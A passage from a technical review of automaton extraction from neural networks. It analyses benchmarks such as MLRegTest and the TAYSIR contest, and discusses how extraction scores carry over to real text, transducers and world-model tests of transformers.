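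The number of states predicts accuracy poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.10 overall and −0.17 with the largest training set. The strongest correlation was −0.50, for GRUs with the largest training set on short border pairs. Counting modulo a number is hard to learn even with two states. For the language with an even number of *a*'s over 16 symbols, with only 1,000 training strings, a GRU reached 99.96% on long border pairs and a transformer 80.92%, while the LSTM and the simple recurrent network stayed at chance. Only 60 of the 1,800 languages require such counting, so an average over the whole suite would hide a method's failure on all of them.

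### Border pairs as a test of extracted automata

The MLRegTest experiments do not involve extraction. But if a method extracted the exact DFA of the target language from a network with the average scores above, the DFA's fidelity to that network would be 94% on short random strings and 78% on short border pairs.

Border pairs also remain a hard test as strings get longer. Suppose a network has perfectly learned the language of strings without 000, and a faulty automaton accepts every string without 0000. On uniformly random strings of length 200, the two disagree only 0.07% of the time. The border set contains every pair of strings of that length in which changing a 1 to a 0 turns an accepted string into a rejected one. The automaton correctly accepts the first string of every pair, but it wrongly accepts the second when the new run of zeros has exactly three symbols, which happens in 69%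 of the pairs. Its fidelity on the border set is therefore about 66%, compared with 65% at length 20. An automaton that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%.

A researcher who does not know the target can build border pairs from the extracted automaton. The automaton accepts one string of each pair and rejects the other, so if the network accepts both or rejects both, it disagrees with the automaton on one of them. Border pairs will miss errors far from the automaton's border. In the e-mail experiment, the network accepted 25.net, which is one insertion away from the valid address 2@5.net, so a set of border pairs could include it. The network also accepted 5x.nem, which is two edits from the nearest valid address, so no border pair of the correct DFA contains it.

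### The TAYSIR contest

The TAYSIR competition, held in March and April 2023, gave every team the same trained networks, which avoids the main obstacle to comparing scores on the Tomita grammars. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers trained more than 10,000 networks and chose 21. The first track had 11 networks that accept or reject strings, and the second had 10 language models, which estimate how likely each symbol is to come next. Each track had one transformer, and the other networks included simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs.

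| Source of the data | What it contains | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MLRegTest | six of its regular languages | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Enzyme data | protein sequences, labelled as enzymes or not | 1.8, 1.11 |
| Omphalos, a contest from the 2000s | strings from artificial context-free grammars, the type that can describe balanced parentheses | 1.9, 1.10 |
| PAutomaC, a contest on learning probabilistic automata | strings from randomly generated probabilistic machines | 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.6 |
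| SPiCe, a contest on predicting the next symbol | text, software, protein and synthetic sequences | 2.4, 2.5, 2.7 to 2.10 |

Teams received the networks and the validation data, usually about a tenth of each data set, but not the training or test strings. They could submit any kind of model. Even where true labels existed, the organisers measured errors against the network's output, so the contest tested fidelity. More than 40 teams registered, and seven submitted over 700 models in total.

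The organisers dropped data sets on which no network did well, and networks that their own baseline, a k-means clustering method, already reproduced nearly perfectly. On the remaining MLRegTest tasks with a listed baseline result, the baseline's error was between 45% and 52%. Because of this selection, these errors don't show how well clustering works in general.

### What the score rewarded

The score combined error, memory and running time, and lower was better:

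Score = ½ · error + ¼ · (model's memory / network's memory) + ¼ · (model's time / network's time)

Memory use was a poor measure of a model's simplicity. TAYSIR's *User Manual* (2023) warned that the required software package used about 120 MB on its own, and Eyraud and colleagues confirm that even a model that always gave the same answer needed that much. Muškardin and colleagues, whose team won the contest, put the size of a 1,000-state DFA over ten symbols at 37 kB. Their 7,708-state automaton for task 1.1 used 122 MB, and their eight-state automaton for task 1.2 used 120 MB.

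Solving for the network's own memory from three entries' published scores for each task gives about 355 MB on tasks 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4. The fixed 120 MB therefore added about 0.085 to a score, as much as an error rate of 17% would. Changing the versions of the software libraries could save around 30 MB, which would lower a score as much as cutting the error rate by about four percentage points. Running time added less than 0.01 to the scores of the top three entries on these tasks.

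Memory use decided the ranking on tasks 1.2 to 1.7, where the leading entries had errors at or very near 0. The team kawa_yo won all six using only 89 to 93 MB. It also won task 1.8, despite a slightly higher error than Muškardin's team. On task 1.10, kawa_yo's error was 6.8% and the winner's was 1.5%, yet their scores were close, at 0.100 and 0.094 respectively.

### Results on the classification tasks

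The table gives the errors and state counts of the automata extracted by the winning team and by the runner-up, neuralchecker. *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) describes neuralchecker's methods. Both teams used query learning without looking inside the networks. For tasks 1.9 to 1.11, the winner's state counts are estimates based on the number of learning rounds, since its algorithm needs about one round per state.

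| Task | Data | Network's accuracy on the true labels | Winner: error | Winner: states | neuralchecker: error | neuralchecker: states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | MLRegTest | 99.8% | 7.5% | 7,708 | 8.4% | 38,400 |
| 1.2 | MLRegTest | 99.8% | 0 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| 1.3 | MLRegTest | 100% | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.4 | MLRegTest, same language as 1.2 | 99.9% | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1.5 | MLRegTest | 100% | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
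| 1.6 | MLRegTest | 99.7% | 0.002% | 18 | 0.001% | 2 |
| 1.7 | MLRegTest | 100% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.8 | Enzymes | 73.0% | 32.68% | no useful model | 32.70% | 1 |
| 1.9 | Omphalos | 63.9% | 0.7% | about 200 | 3.1% | 33,700 |
| 1.10 | Omphalos | 64.7% | 1.5% | about 1,500 | 5.2% | 18,300 |
| 1.11 | Enzymes | 59.8% | 0.8% | about 500 | 2.2% | 16,000 |

(Muškardin's team prints its error rates as percentages, but most of them are fractions, so its 0.075% for task 1.1 means 7.5%. Its 0.0002% for task 1.6 does not match the contest's results either, which give 0.002%.)

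Tasks 1.2 to 1.7 count as solved, but zero error did not mean exact recovery of the target language. The network for task 1.2 mislabels about 0.2% of the test strings, and the winner's automaton agrees with it on every test string, including those. The correct DFA would therefore have had a higher error in this contest.

An automaton with zero test error could also still differ from the network. For task 1.2, the two teams submitted automata with eight and nine states, and neither made any errors on a test set that, judging by the error rates, had 100,000 strings. Muškardin's team got a ten-state automaton with stronger testing. Query learning returns minimal DFAs, so at most one of the three can match the network exactly.

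According to its MLRegTest label, the language in task 1.7 forbids blocks of up to four symbols, a rule that no two-state DFA can represent. Both teams nevertheless submitted a two-state DFA that agreed with the network on every test string, and the network agreed with the true labels on practically all of them. On task 1.6, neuralchecker made 129 membership queries, exactly the number needed for the empty string, the 64 single symbols and 64 strings of two symbols. Its two-state automaton made one error in 100,000. The test strings evidently failed to separate these automata from the real languages. Eyraud and colleagues do not state which of MLRegTest's four kinds of test set they used, and judging these extractions would require results on border pairs.

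### A regular language that nobody extracted well

Task 1.1 is the exception among the MLRegTest tasks. Its language uses only four symbols and combines counting modulo a number with another rule. The network is a simple recurrent network with 32 hidden values that reads each string in both directions. A 200-state automaton had an error of 12%, and one with 7,708 states had an error of 7.5%.

Both teams extracted automata that were many times larger than the DFA of the target language and made far more errors. No language in MLRegTest needs more than 613 states, and the network labels 99.8% of test strings correctly. If the contest used the same test set for both measurements, the target language's DFA would have had an error of about 0.2%.

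Muškardin's team suspects that the network behaves like a recogniser for a context-free language. Another possible explanation is that query learning starts with very short strings, while MLRegTest's training strings have 20 to 29 symbols. The network may answer arbitrarily on strings shorter than any it was trained on, and the algorithm then has to build states to reproduce those answers. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the networks for tasks 1.2 to 1.7 were trained on strings of the same lengths and did not cause this problem. However, neural networks learn to count modulo a number less well than they learn other rules, so this network may answer irregularly on more strings.

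The 7,708-state automaton also shows how misleading reused test strings can be. It agrees with the network on all 10,000 validation strings that the teams received, because Muškardin's team had used those strings to search for counterexamples. Perfect agreement on an independent sample of that size would put the error below 0.03% with 95% confidence, but the error on the hidden test set was 250 times that bound.

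### Models that ignore their input

On the last four tasks, several entries have errors that match each other or add up to exactly 1. The error rates fit test sets of 4,774 enzyme strings and 2,411 Omphalos strings, which gives these numbers of errors:

| Task | Test strings | Baseline | kawa_yo | neuralchecker | Winner on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 4,774 | 1,561 | 1,561 | 1,561 | 1,560 |
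| 1.9 | 2,411 | 2,236 | 175 | 74 | 18 |
| 1.10 | 2,411 | 164 | 164 | 126 | 36 |
| 1.11 | 4,774 | 3,390 | 1,384 | 105 | 40 |

On task 1.9 the errors of the baseline and kawa_yo add up to 2,411, and on task 1.11 they add up to 4,774. This pattern would appear if one model accepted every string and the other rejected every string. If the network accepts 175 of 2,411 strings, the model that rejects everything makes 175 errors and the one that accepts everything makes the other 2,236. Both models rejecting everything would explain the tie on task 1.8.

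The teams' papers confirm that one of these entries is constant, but for the others this is an inference. Mayr and colleagues write that on task 1.8 they tried every technique they had, that longer runs gave larger and worse models, and that they finally submitted a model that always returns False. The baseline and kawa_yo made the same number of errors as that model, so they very probably rejected everything too. The automaton from Muškardin's team was right on one more string, but the team reports that it could not identify any meaningful structure in the network. So even the best result on task 1.8 is practically useless as a description of the network.

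The TAYSIR contest's website, *Transformers+RNN*, lists papers from three teams but none from kawa_yo, so it offers no paper to check for that team. The third listed paper, *Exploring a Hybrid Approach of Hidden Markov Model and Gaussian Mixture Model* (Hakimi, Benyacoub and Ouzineb, 2023), reports the same error as the baseline on tasks 1.9 and 1.11. On task 1.10, its error is 93.2% and the baseline's is 6.8%, which add up to exactly 100%. The paper does not mention constant answers and concludes that the extracted models reproduced the networks' behaviour.

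Hakimi and colleagues' model also matches the baseline's error to the last digit on four MLRegTest tasks. On tasks 1.2 and 1.3, the error is 50%, as a constant answer would give on a balanced test set. On 1.1 and 1.5, it is 44.8% and 52.1%. The networks for these two tasks are almost perfectly accurate and MLRegTest's test sets are balanced, so a constant answer would have given an error much closer to 50%. The model and the baseline probably gave the same answers on these tasks for some other reason.

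The low errors on tasks 1.9 to 1.11 are also easier to judge against the constant answers. On task 1.10, the constant answer is 93.2% faithful, and the winner's automaton improves on it by 5.3 points with roughly 1,500 states. On task 1.11, the constant answer is only 71.0% faithful, and the winner's automaton reaches 99.2% with about 500 states.

Tasks 1.8 and 1.11 use the same enzyme data, and in this one comparison the more accurate network was harder to extract. The LSTM in task 1.11 classifies 59.8% of the proteins correctly, and an automaton can imitate it closely. The GRU in task 1.8 classifies 73.0% correctly, but no team beat a constant answer by more than one string.

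### Results on the language models

In the second track, a model had to reproduce the probability the network gave each test string. The error was the average squared difference between the model's and the network's probabilities, multiplied by a large constant because the differences are small. Muškardin's team sorted the network's outputs on the validation strings into 10 to 200 intervals and treated each interval as one output symbol. They then learned a Moore machine, an automaton with an output at every state, which returned the average value of the interval it reached. These machines had 55 to 1,412 states.

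Eyraud and colleagues write that the team won every task in this track, but their results show neuralchecker ahead on task 2.8, with a score of 0.057 against 0.060. Its model for that task had four states.

Some of these tasks could hardly separate good models from bad ones. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, so it becomes tiny for long strings. On task 2.7, which uses protein sequences, neuralchecker's error on the validation strings was 8 · 10⁻³⁴ even after multiplication by a million, so its probabilities typically differed from the network's by around 3 · 10⁻²⁰. The network's probabilities must be about as small, so a model that returned 0 for every string would presumably also have had an error of 0. Tasks 2.7 and 2.9 use the same data, and both leading teams have an error of exactly 0 on both. Mayr and colleagues also report that none of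 their models in this track passed their own sampling test, which allowed 1% disagreement.

### Test suites since 2023

The TAYSIR organisers published the networks, data and scoring scripts, hoping researchers would adopt them as a lasting benchmark. A limited search found no second contest up to October 2026, and newer extraction papers use their own sets of test languages. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) uses the Tomita grammars, languages that count modulo a number, and a larger set of formal languages from research on transformers.

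*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) extends the tests to sequences of numbers. It extracts register automata, which can store input values and compare later values with them. The benchmarks include trend patterns in sequences of rational numbers, the MNIST images of handwritten digits, and versions of the seven Tomita grammars in which two data values stand for the two symbols. The report runs the extraction on 190 combinations of benchmark, network and metric.

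Its networks reach at least 97.75% accuracy on every synthetic benchmark and 98.5% on MNIST, measured on balanced test sets. A low error for an extracted model therefore can't be explained by the network having learned little, as it could in TAYSIR's last classification tasks. The report also adjusts for repeated testing, as Angluin's schedule does. For each test, it divides the permitted error probabilities by B, the maximum number of candidates the extraction may test, which requires only slightly larger samples.

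## Do scores on small regular languages carry over to real sequence data?

Most extraction scores come from artificial languages with small alphabets. Each Tomita grammar uses two symbols and has a known correct automaton of at most five states. The labels contain no errors, and the network has usually learned the language almost perfectly. Someone explaining a network that classifies film reviews may have none of these advantages.

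Van der Wart complained in 2020 that researchers had tested the vast majority of methods only on language induction or on small artificial networks, so nobody could tell whether they work in practice. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, contrast their noisy data with "small toy grammars". They know of only one earlier study that extracted automata from naturally occurring data, a 1998 experiment on sequences of part-of-speech tags. At least three groups have worked on text since 2019, so that count is too low, but such studies are still few.

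Critics argue that large alphabets, the lack of a known correct automaton, noisy labels and inaccurate networks each make extraction harder or its scores less meaningful. The evidence is strongest for the claim about large alphabets.

### A known answer, clean labels and accurate networks

Wang and colleagues defend the use of small grammars because, for a real data set, it is uncertain what the correct DFA is or whether one exists, which could affect any conclusion about whether extraction works reliably. If an automaton extracted from a film-review network classifies only 70% of reviews correctly, the extraction may have failed, the network may have learned badly, some labels may be wrong, or no automaton of a reasonable size may fit the data. The last two explanations are impossible for a Tomita grammar.

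Real data usually comes without a known correct DFA, which is a good reason to test exact recovery on known languages, but fidelity can be measured without one. A network trained to classify reviews can label any new review, so a researcher can compare its labels with the automaton's. If the network is 75% accurate and the automaton agrees with it on 99% of new reviews, the extraction worked, and almost all of the automaton's errors come from the network or the labels.

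Whether a correct DFA exists is also partly a question of size. As Wang and colleagues point out, any language has a DFA if its alphabet and string length are both limited. A simple sentiment rule is that a review is positive if it contains more positive words than negative ones. Without a length limit, the language this rule defines is not regular, like balanced parentheses. For reviews of up to 50 words, a DFA with 51 states is enough. It tracks the lead of positive over negative words from −25 to 25 and stays at the limit if the lead goes further, since the remaining words can no longer reverse the result. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, that DFA has about a million transitions, although a person could state the rule in one sentence and two word lists.

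Noisy labels and inaccurate networks affect fidelity less than one might expect. A trained network always gives the same string the same answer, so a method that extracts from its answers never encounters contradictory labels. Low accuracy doesn't prevent high fidelity either, as Dong and colleagues' extracted models for grammar 5 showed. On TAYSIR's enzyme data, the more accurate of two networks was harder to extract. Fidelity seems to depend on the complexity of the network's own rule, which accuracy does not measure.

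Knowing the form of the answer in advance can also mislead. Da Silva and Yovine studied a transformer trained to recognise balanced parentheses. They extracted a grammar with VPL*, an extension of L* to nested languages, which queries the network only on balanced strings and treats all others as rejected. VPL* returned the correct two-rule grammar. But when the alphabet contains only the two parentheses, the balanced strings are the whole target language, so VPL* would return the same grammar for a network that accepts everything. When Da Silva and Yovine changed the method to also query the network on unbalanced strings, the transformer accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 tested. These strings were not a random sample, so 79% is not an estimate of the error rate, but the extracted grammar clearly did not describe the network.

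### What a large vocabulary costs

Query learning must find the next state for every pair of state and symbol. L* stores the network's answers in a table with one row for the empty string and one for each pair, so the table for n states and k symbols has at least 1 + nk rows. Each column is a suffix that helps tell states apart. Ten states need at least four columns, because three yes/no answers can distinguish only eight states.

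| Alphabet | Symbols | Transitions in a ten-state DFA | Smallest possible table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammars | 2 | 20 | 84 answers |
| Letters and parentheses | 28 | 280 | 1,124 answers |
| Largest in MLRegTest | 64 | 640 | 2,564 answers |
| Film reviews | 20,995 | 209,950 | 839,804 answers |

The last row uses the vocabulary that Dong and colleagues give for 10,662 sentences from the review site Rotten Tomatoes. When they ran the query learning method of Weiss and colleagues on networks trained on this data, it did not finish within their 400-second limit. Filling even the smallest table in that time would require about 2,100 answers per second, not counting the search for counterexamples. Faster hardware could reach that rate, but the resulting DFA would still have more than 200,000 transitions.

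The method also ran out of time on IMDB film reviews, for which Dong and colleagues give a vocabulary of 388,441 words. They used only the 4,663 reviews of up to 50 words, which contain at most 233,150 words in total, so the vocabulary figure can't describe those reviews. It presumably comes from the full set of 50,000.

Hidden-state clustering avoids these queries because it reads transitions off the network's runs on existing texts, but those texts do not cover all the transitions. The Rotten Tomatoes training set has 8,528 sentences of about 21 words, or roughly 179,000 words. With ten clusters there are 209,950 transitions, so at least 15% of them would have no example even if no cluster-word pair occurred twice. The real share must be much larger, because common words make up most of any text. A word that occurs once gives evidence for only one of its ten transitions, and the other nine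 have to be guessed.

*Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (Wei, Zhang and Sun, 2022) describes the same dilemma. Query learning works on formal languages but does not scale to natural language, while the methods that scale are imprecise. A follow-up, *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Language Tasks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), names two causes. One is transition sparsity, the lack of examples described above, and the other is context loss, where the automaton retains too little of the preceding text. Their method fills in missing transitions by an empirical rule and adjusts the remaining ones to preserve more context.

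### Film reviews

Dong and colleagues tested one method on both artificial languages and text, which allows a direct comparison. Their automaton avoids the vocabulary problem because its symbols are clusters of hidden states instead of words. The table gives test-set results, with the Tomita rows averaged over the seven grammars.

| Data | Network | Network's accuracy | Automaton's accuracy | Fidelity |
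|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammars | LSTM | 90.9% | 87.8% | 95.0% |
| Tomita grammars | GRU | 91.4% | 88.3% | 95.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | LSTM | 77.5% | 76.0% | 93.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | GRU | 77.3% | 76.3% | 92.0% |
| IMDB, short reviews | LSTM | 84.4% | 82.6% | 95.3% |
| IMDB, short reviews | GRU | 84.2% | 79.6% | 85.5% |

Fidelity on text is nearly as high as on the Tomita grammars, except for the GRU on IMDB. But the automaton's input is the sequence of clusters that the network's hidden states fall into, not the review itself. The network's answer depends only on its last hidden state, so the last cluster alone should predict that answer fairly well.

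With two clusters, the extracted automata used only the last cluster to predict the label. They had five states: a start state, one for each cluster and one for each label. The method never merges states that end in different clusters, so the state after the last word depends only on the last cluster. A lookup table with the network's most common label for each last cluster would therefore make the same predictions, up to rounding in the learned probabilities. With more clusters, the automata grew and could also use earlier clusters, but Dong and colleagues do not compare them with such a table, so the benefit of the extra states is unknown.

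The number of states did not carry over from the Tomita grammars. These are the sizes of the automata extracted from the GRUs:

| Data | 2 clusters | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammars | 5 | 7 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 5 | 11 | 18 | 12 | 48 |
| IMDB, short reviews | 5 | 46 | 46 | 567 | 1,505 |

On IMDB, accuracy and fidelity sometimes fell as clusters were added. Dong and colleagues suspect this happened because their learning algorithm failed to find a concise model. The reviews they used were also the easiest part of the data set, since a 50-word limit kept only 9% of the reviews.

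The ranking of methods carried over to text in one comparison but not in another. An older clustering method, which keeps only the most frequent transitions, averaged 64% fidelity on the Tomita grammars, against 94% for the new method. The gap was similar on text, at 64% against 89% for Rotten Tomatoes and 62% against 96% for IMDB. Query learning beat the new method on the artificial languages by an average of 3.4 percentage points of fidelity, but on text it could not finish and produced nothing.

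A natural baseline for sentiment is a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a score for each word and ignores word order. Dong and colleagues do not report one. They may even have made the task easier for such a classifier by removing stop words, very common words that carry little meaning on their own. In their example sentence, this deletes the opening "not" (misprinted as "ont") and the later "but", the words that make order matter.

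The baseline is especially important for weighted automata, because a weighted automaton with two states can compute a bag-of-words model exactly. A weighted automaton has a matrix for each word and multiplies the matrices in the order of the text. Suppose a word with score s has the matrix with rows (1, s) and (0, 1). Multiplying it by the matrix for a word with score t gives the rows (1, s + t) and (0, 1), so after the last word the top right entry is the sum of all the scores. High fidelity on text therefore isn't evidence that a network keeps track of anything beyond a running total. A researcher could test whether it does by fitting a bag-of-words model to the network's answers and checking how much better the automaton does.

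Wei and colleagues report that their 2022 method extracts weighted automata more precisely than earlier methods on two widely used text data sets. A comparison with a bag-of-words model would be needed to tell how much of that precision depends on word order.

Hong, Segre and Wang (2022) focus instead on automaton size in *AdaAX*. They argue that earlier methods produce inaccurate or overly large automata because they divide up the hidden states before extraction begins. AdaAX starts from small sets of hidden states, identified from word patterns in the data, and merges them step by step, so the user can give up some fidelity for a smaller automaton. Hong and colleagues report higher fidelity and much smaller automata than the baselines on both synthetic and real data. If so, the advantage of merging late carries over to real data. Their automata also read the words themselves, unlike those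 of Dong and colleagues.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether their automata could detect adversarial texts, which are reviews altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. The automaton gives each label a probability, and a review is suspicious if the two probabilities are close. On 1,000 normal and 1,000 altered reviews, the chance that an altered review looked more suspicious than a normal one was about 85% for Rotten Tomatoes and 92% for IMDB with ten clusters. Even on the same data, automata with higher accuracy or fidelity were not reliably better at detecting altered reviews.

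### Word forms, pronunciation and spelling

Ginn and colleagues extract finite-state transducers, automata that write one or more output symbols for each input symbol they read. A transducer can turn a verb and its grammatical features into the right form, such as *run* into *runs*. The data are real, but the symbols are mainly letters and grammatical tags, so the alphabets are far smaller than a word vocabulary.

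They train a small recurrent network to predict the output symbols and cluster its hidden states with k-means. If a cluster has several frequent transitions on the same symbol, they split it with a classifier, an idea taken from Weiss and colleagues. Even with small alphabets, the training words leave many transitions without examples. They therefore also feed made-up strings to the network. Without these strings, accuracy fell by two to eight percentage points on three of the four data sets they checked and rose by less than one point on the fourth.

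The next table gives the average share of test words for which the whole output was correct. OSTIA is a classical algorithm that learns transducers directly from examples. The experts were linguistics students who wrote transducers by hand, in about 40 hours each.

| Task | Data sets | OSTIA | Extracted transducers | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms | 22 | 16% | 76% | 90% (experts) |
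| Pronunciation from spelling | 15 | 6% | 33% | none |
| Modern from historical spelling | 7 | 44% | 51% | 37% (leaving the word unchanged) |

OSTIA fits its training data perfectly, although some runs reached a time limit before merging all the states they could. It scored 16% on new word forms, so a perfect score on familiar strings does not guarantee a good score on new ones.

In the last row, the extracted transducer was right on 80% of Slovenian words, but the simple baseline of leaving every word unchanged was right on 75%. For Hungarian, the two scores were 32% and 6%, so the transducer improved on the baseline by much more, despite its lower score.

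Accuracy on pronunciation is low because the network reads from left to right and has to produce a sound for each letter before it sees the next one, but the next letter determines whether *c* sounds as it does in *cat* or in *cent*. These errors come from the set-up of the network, not the clustering. The source of the other errors is harder to tell because Ginn and colleagues compare the transducers with the correct outputs and do not report how often the transducers agree with the network. Wang and colleagues warned about this uncertainty, and a fidelity score would remove most of it.

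The size of the automata again differs between real data and the Tomita grammars. For Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, the extracted transducer and the expert's both got 96 of 111 test words right. The expert's had 30 states and the extracted one had 280, although the training set contained only 420 words. Ginn and colleagues do not test their method on an artificial language, so its score on one is unknown.

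### Does the network have the right states to extract?

An extraction method can recover the correct automaton only if the network distinguishes the right states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether networks do, without extracting an automaton. The networks predict the next symbol of a sequence, in domains where the true rules form a known DFA. A network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every symbol in it a probability above 1%.

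Earlier studies checked whether the network's most likely next symbol was legal. This check can miss large errors. In the language of strings without 000, the states for "no 0 at the end" and "one 0 at the end" both allow either 0 or 1 next. They differ only when 00 follows, so a network that confuses them would still pass the check in both states.

Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a version of the game Connect 4 in which players fill seven columns with disks until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, no column is full in (1,000/1,001)^7, or 99.3%, of possible states. A network that ignores the board and picks columns at random therefore almost always makes a legal move.

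The compression and distinction tests are based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem. The compression test takes two strings that lead to the same state and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two strings that lead to different states and looks at the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also accepts after only that string. Precision is the share of the shortest continuations the network accepts after only one string that are in fact legal after only that string.

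They applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route lists a starting point and a destination, followed by turn-by-turn directions. The street map has 4,580 intersections, and each state pairs a current position with a destination, so the true DFA has about 21 million states. One transformer learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on a map with randomly altered distances, and one from random walks.

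| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

All three transformers did well on the usual measures of whether a model has learned the map. At least 96% of their routes were valid, the first transformer found the true shortest route 97% of the time, and a simple classifier could identify the current intersection from the transformers' internal values in more than 90% of cases. But when the researchers added detours by replacing one turn in ten with another legal turn, the two transformers trained on shortest routes almost never reached the destination by a valid route.

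The compression score is strict, which makes the low numbers look somewhat worse than they are. For each pair of strings, Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations, and the pair fails if the network accepts any of them after one string but not the other. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of such a mismatch, half of all pairs would fail, as they do for the transformer trained on random walks. That transformer also handled detours at one turn in ten, but its share of valid routes fell to 74% with detours at three turns in four.

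Other evidence supports the conclusion that the transformers' maps were wrong. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the routes the random-walk transformer produced, and the map contained impossible streets that would have to pass over others. When they instead added random errors to correct routes at the transformer's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so the transformer's errors were not just random.

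Othello gives the cleanest comparison between artificial and real data because both follow the same rules and so have the same true DFA. A transformer trained on randomly generated games and one trained on championship games did about equally well on the older tests.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
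| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

A likely reason is that good players never make many of the legal moves, so the championship games contain little evidence about them. Benchmark suites use computer-generated strings chosen to cover a language widely, but natural data may leave out the strings that distinguish its states. This suggests that a method that recovers the right automaton from a network trained on random strings could find no such automaton in a network trained on real ones, even if the underlying rules were the same.

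Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models on seating puzzles involving three people. A state is the set of seating arrangements that fit the statements so far. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was only 0.21. For most pairs of statement lists that left the same arrangements possible, its judgment of at least one further statement depended on which list it had seen. The paper says that no model scored above 0.40 on this test, but its results list 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. All eight models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

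Like exact recovery, these tests require the true DFA. So researchers can apply them to street maps, board games and small logic puzzles, but not to film reviews, for which no one has a correct automaton.
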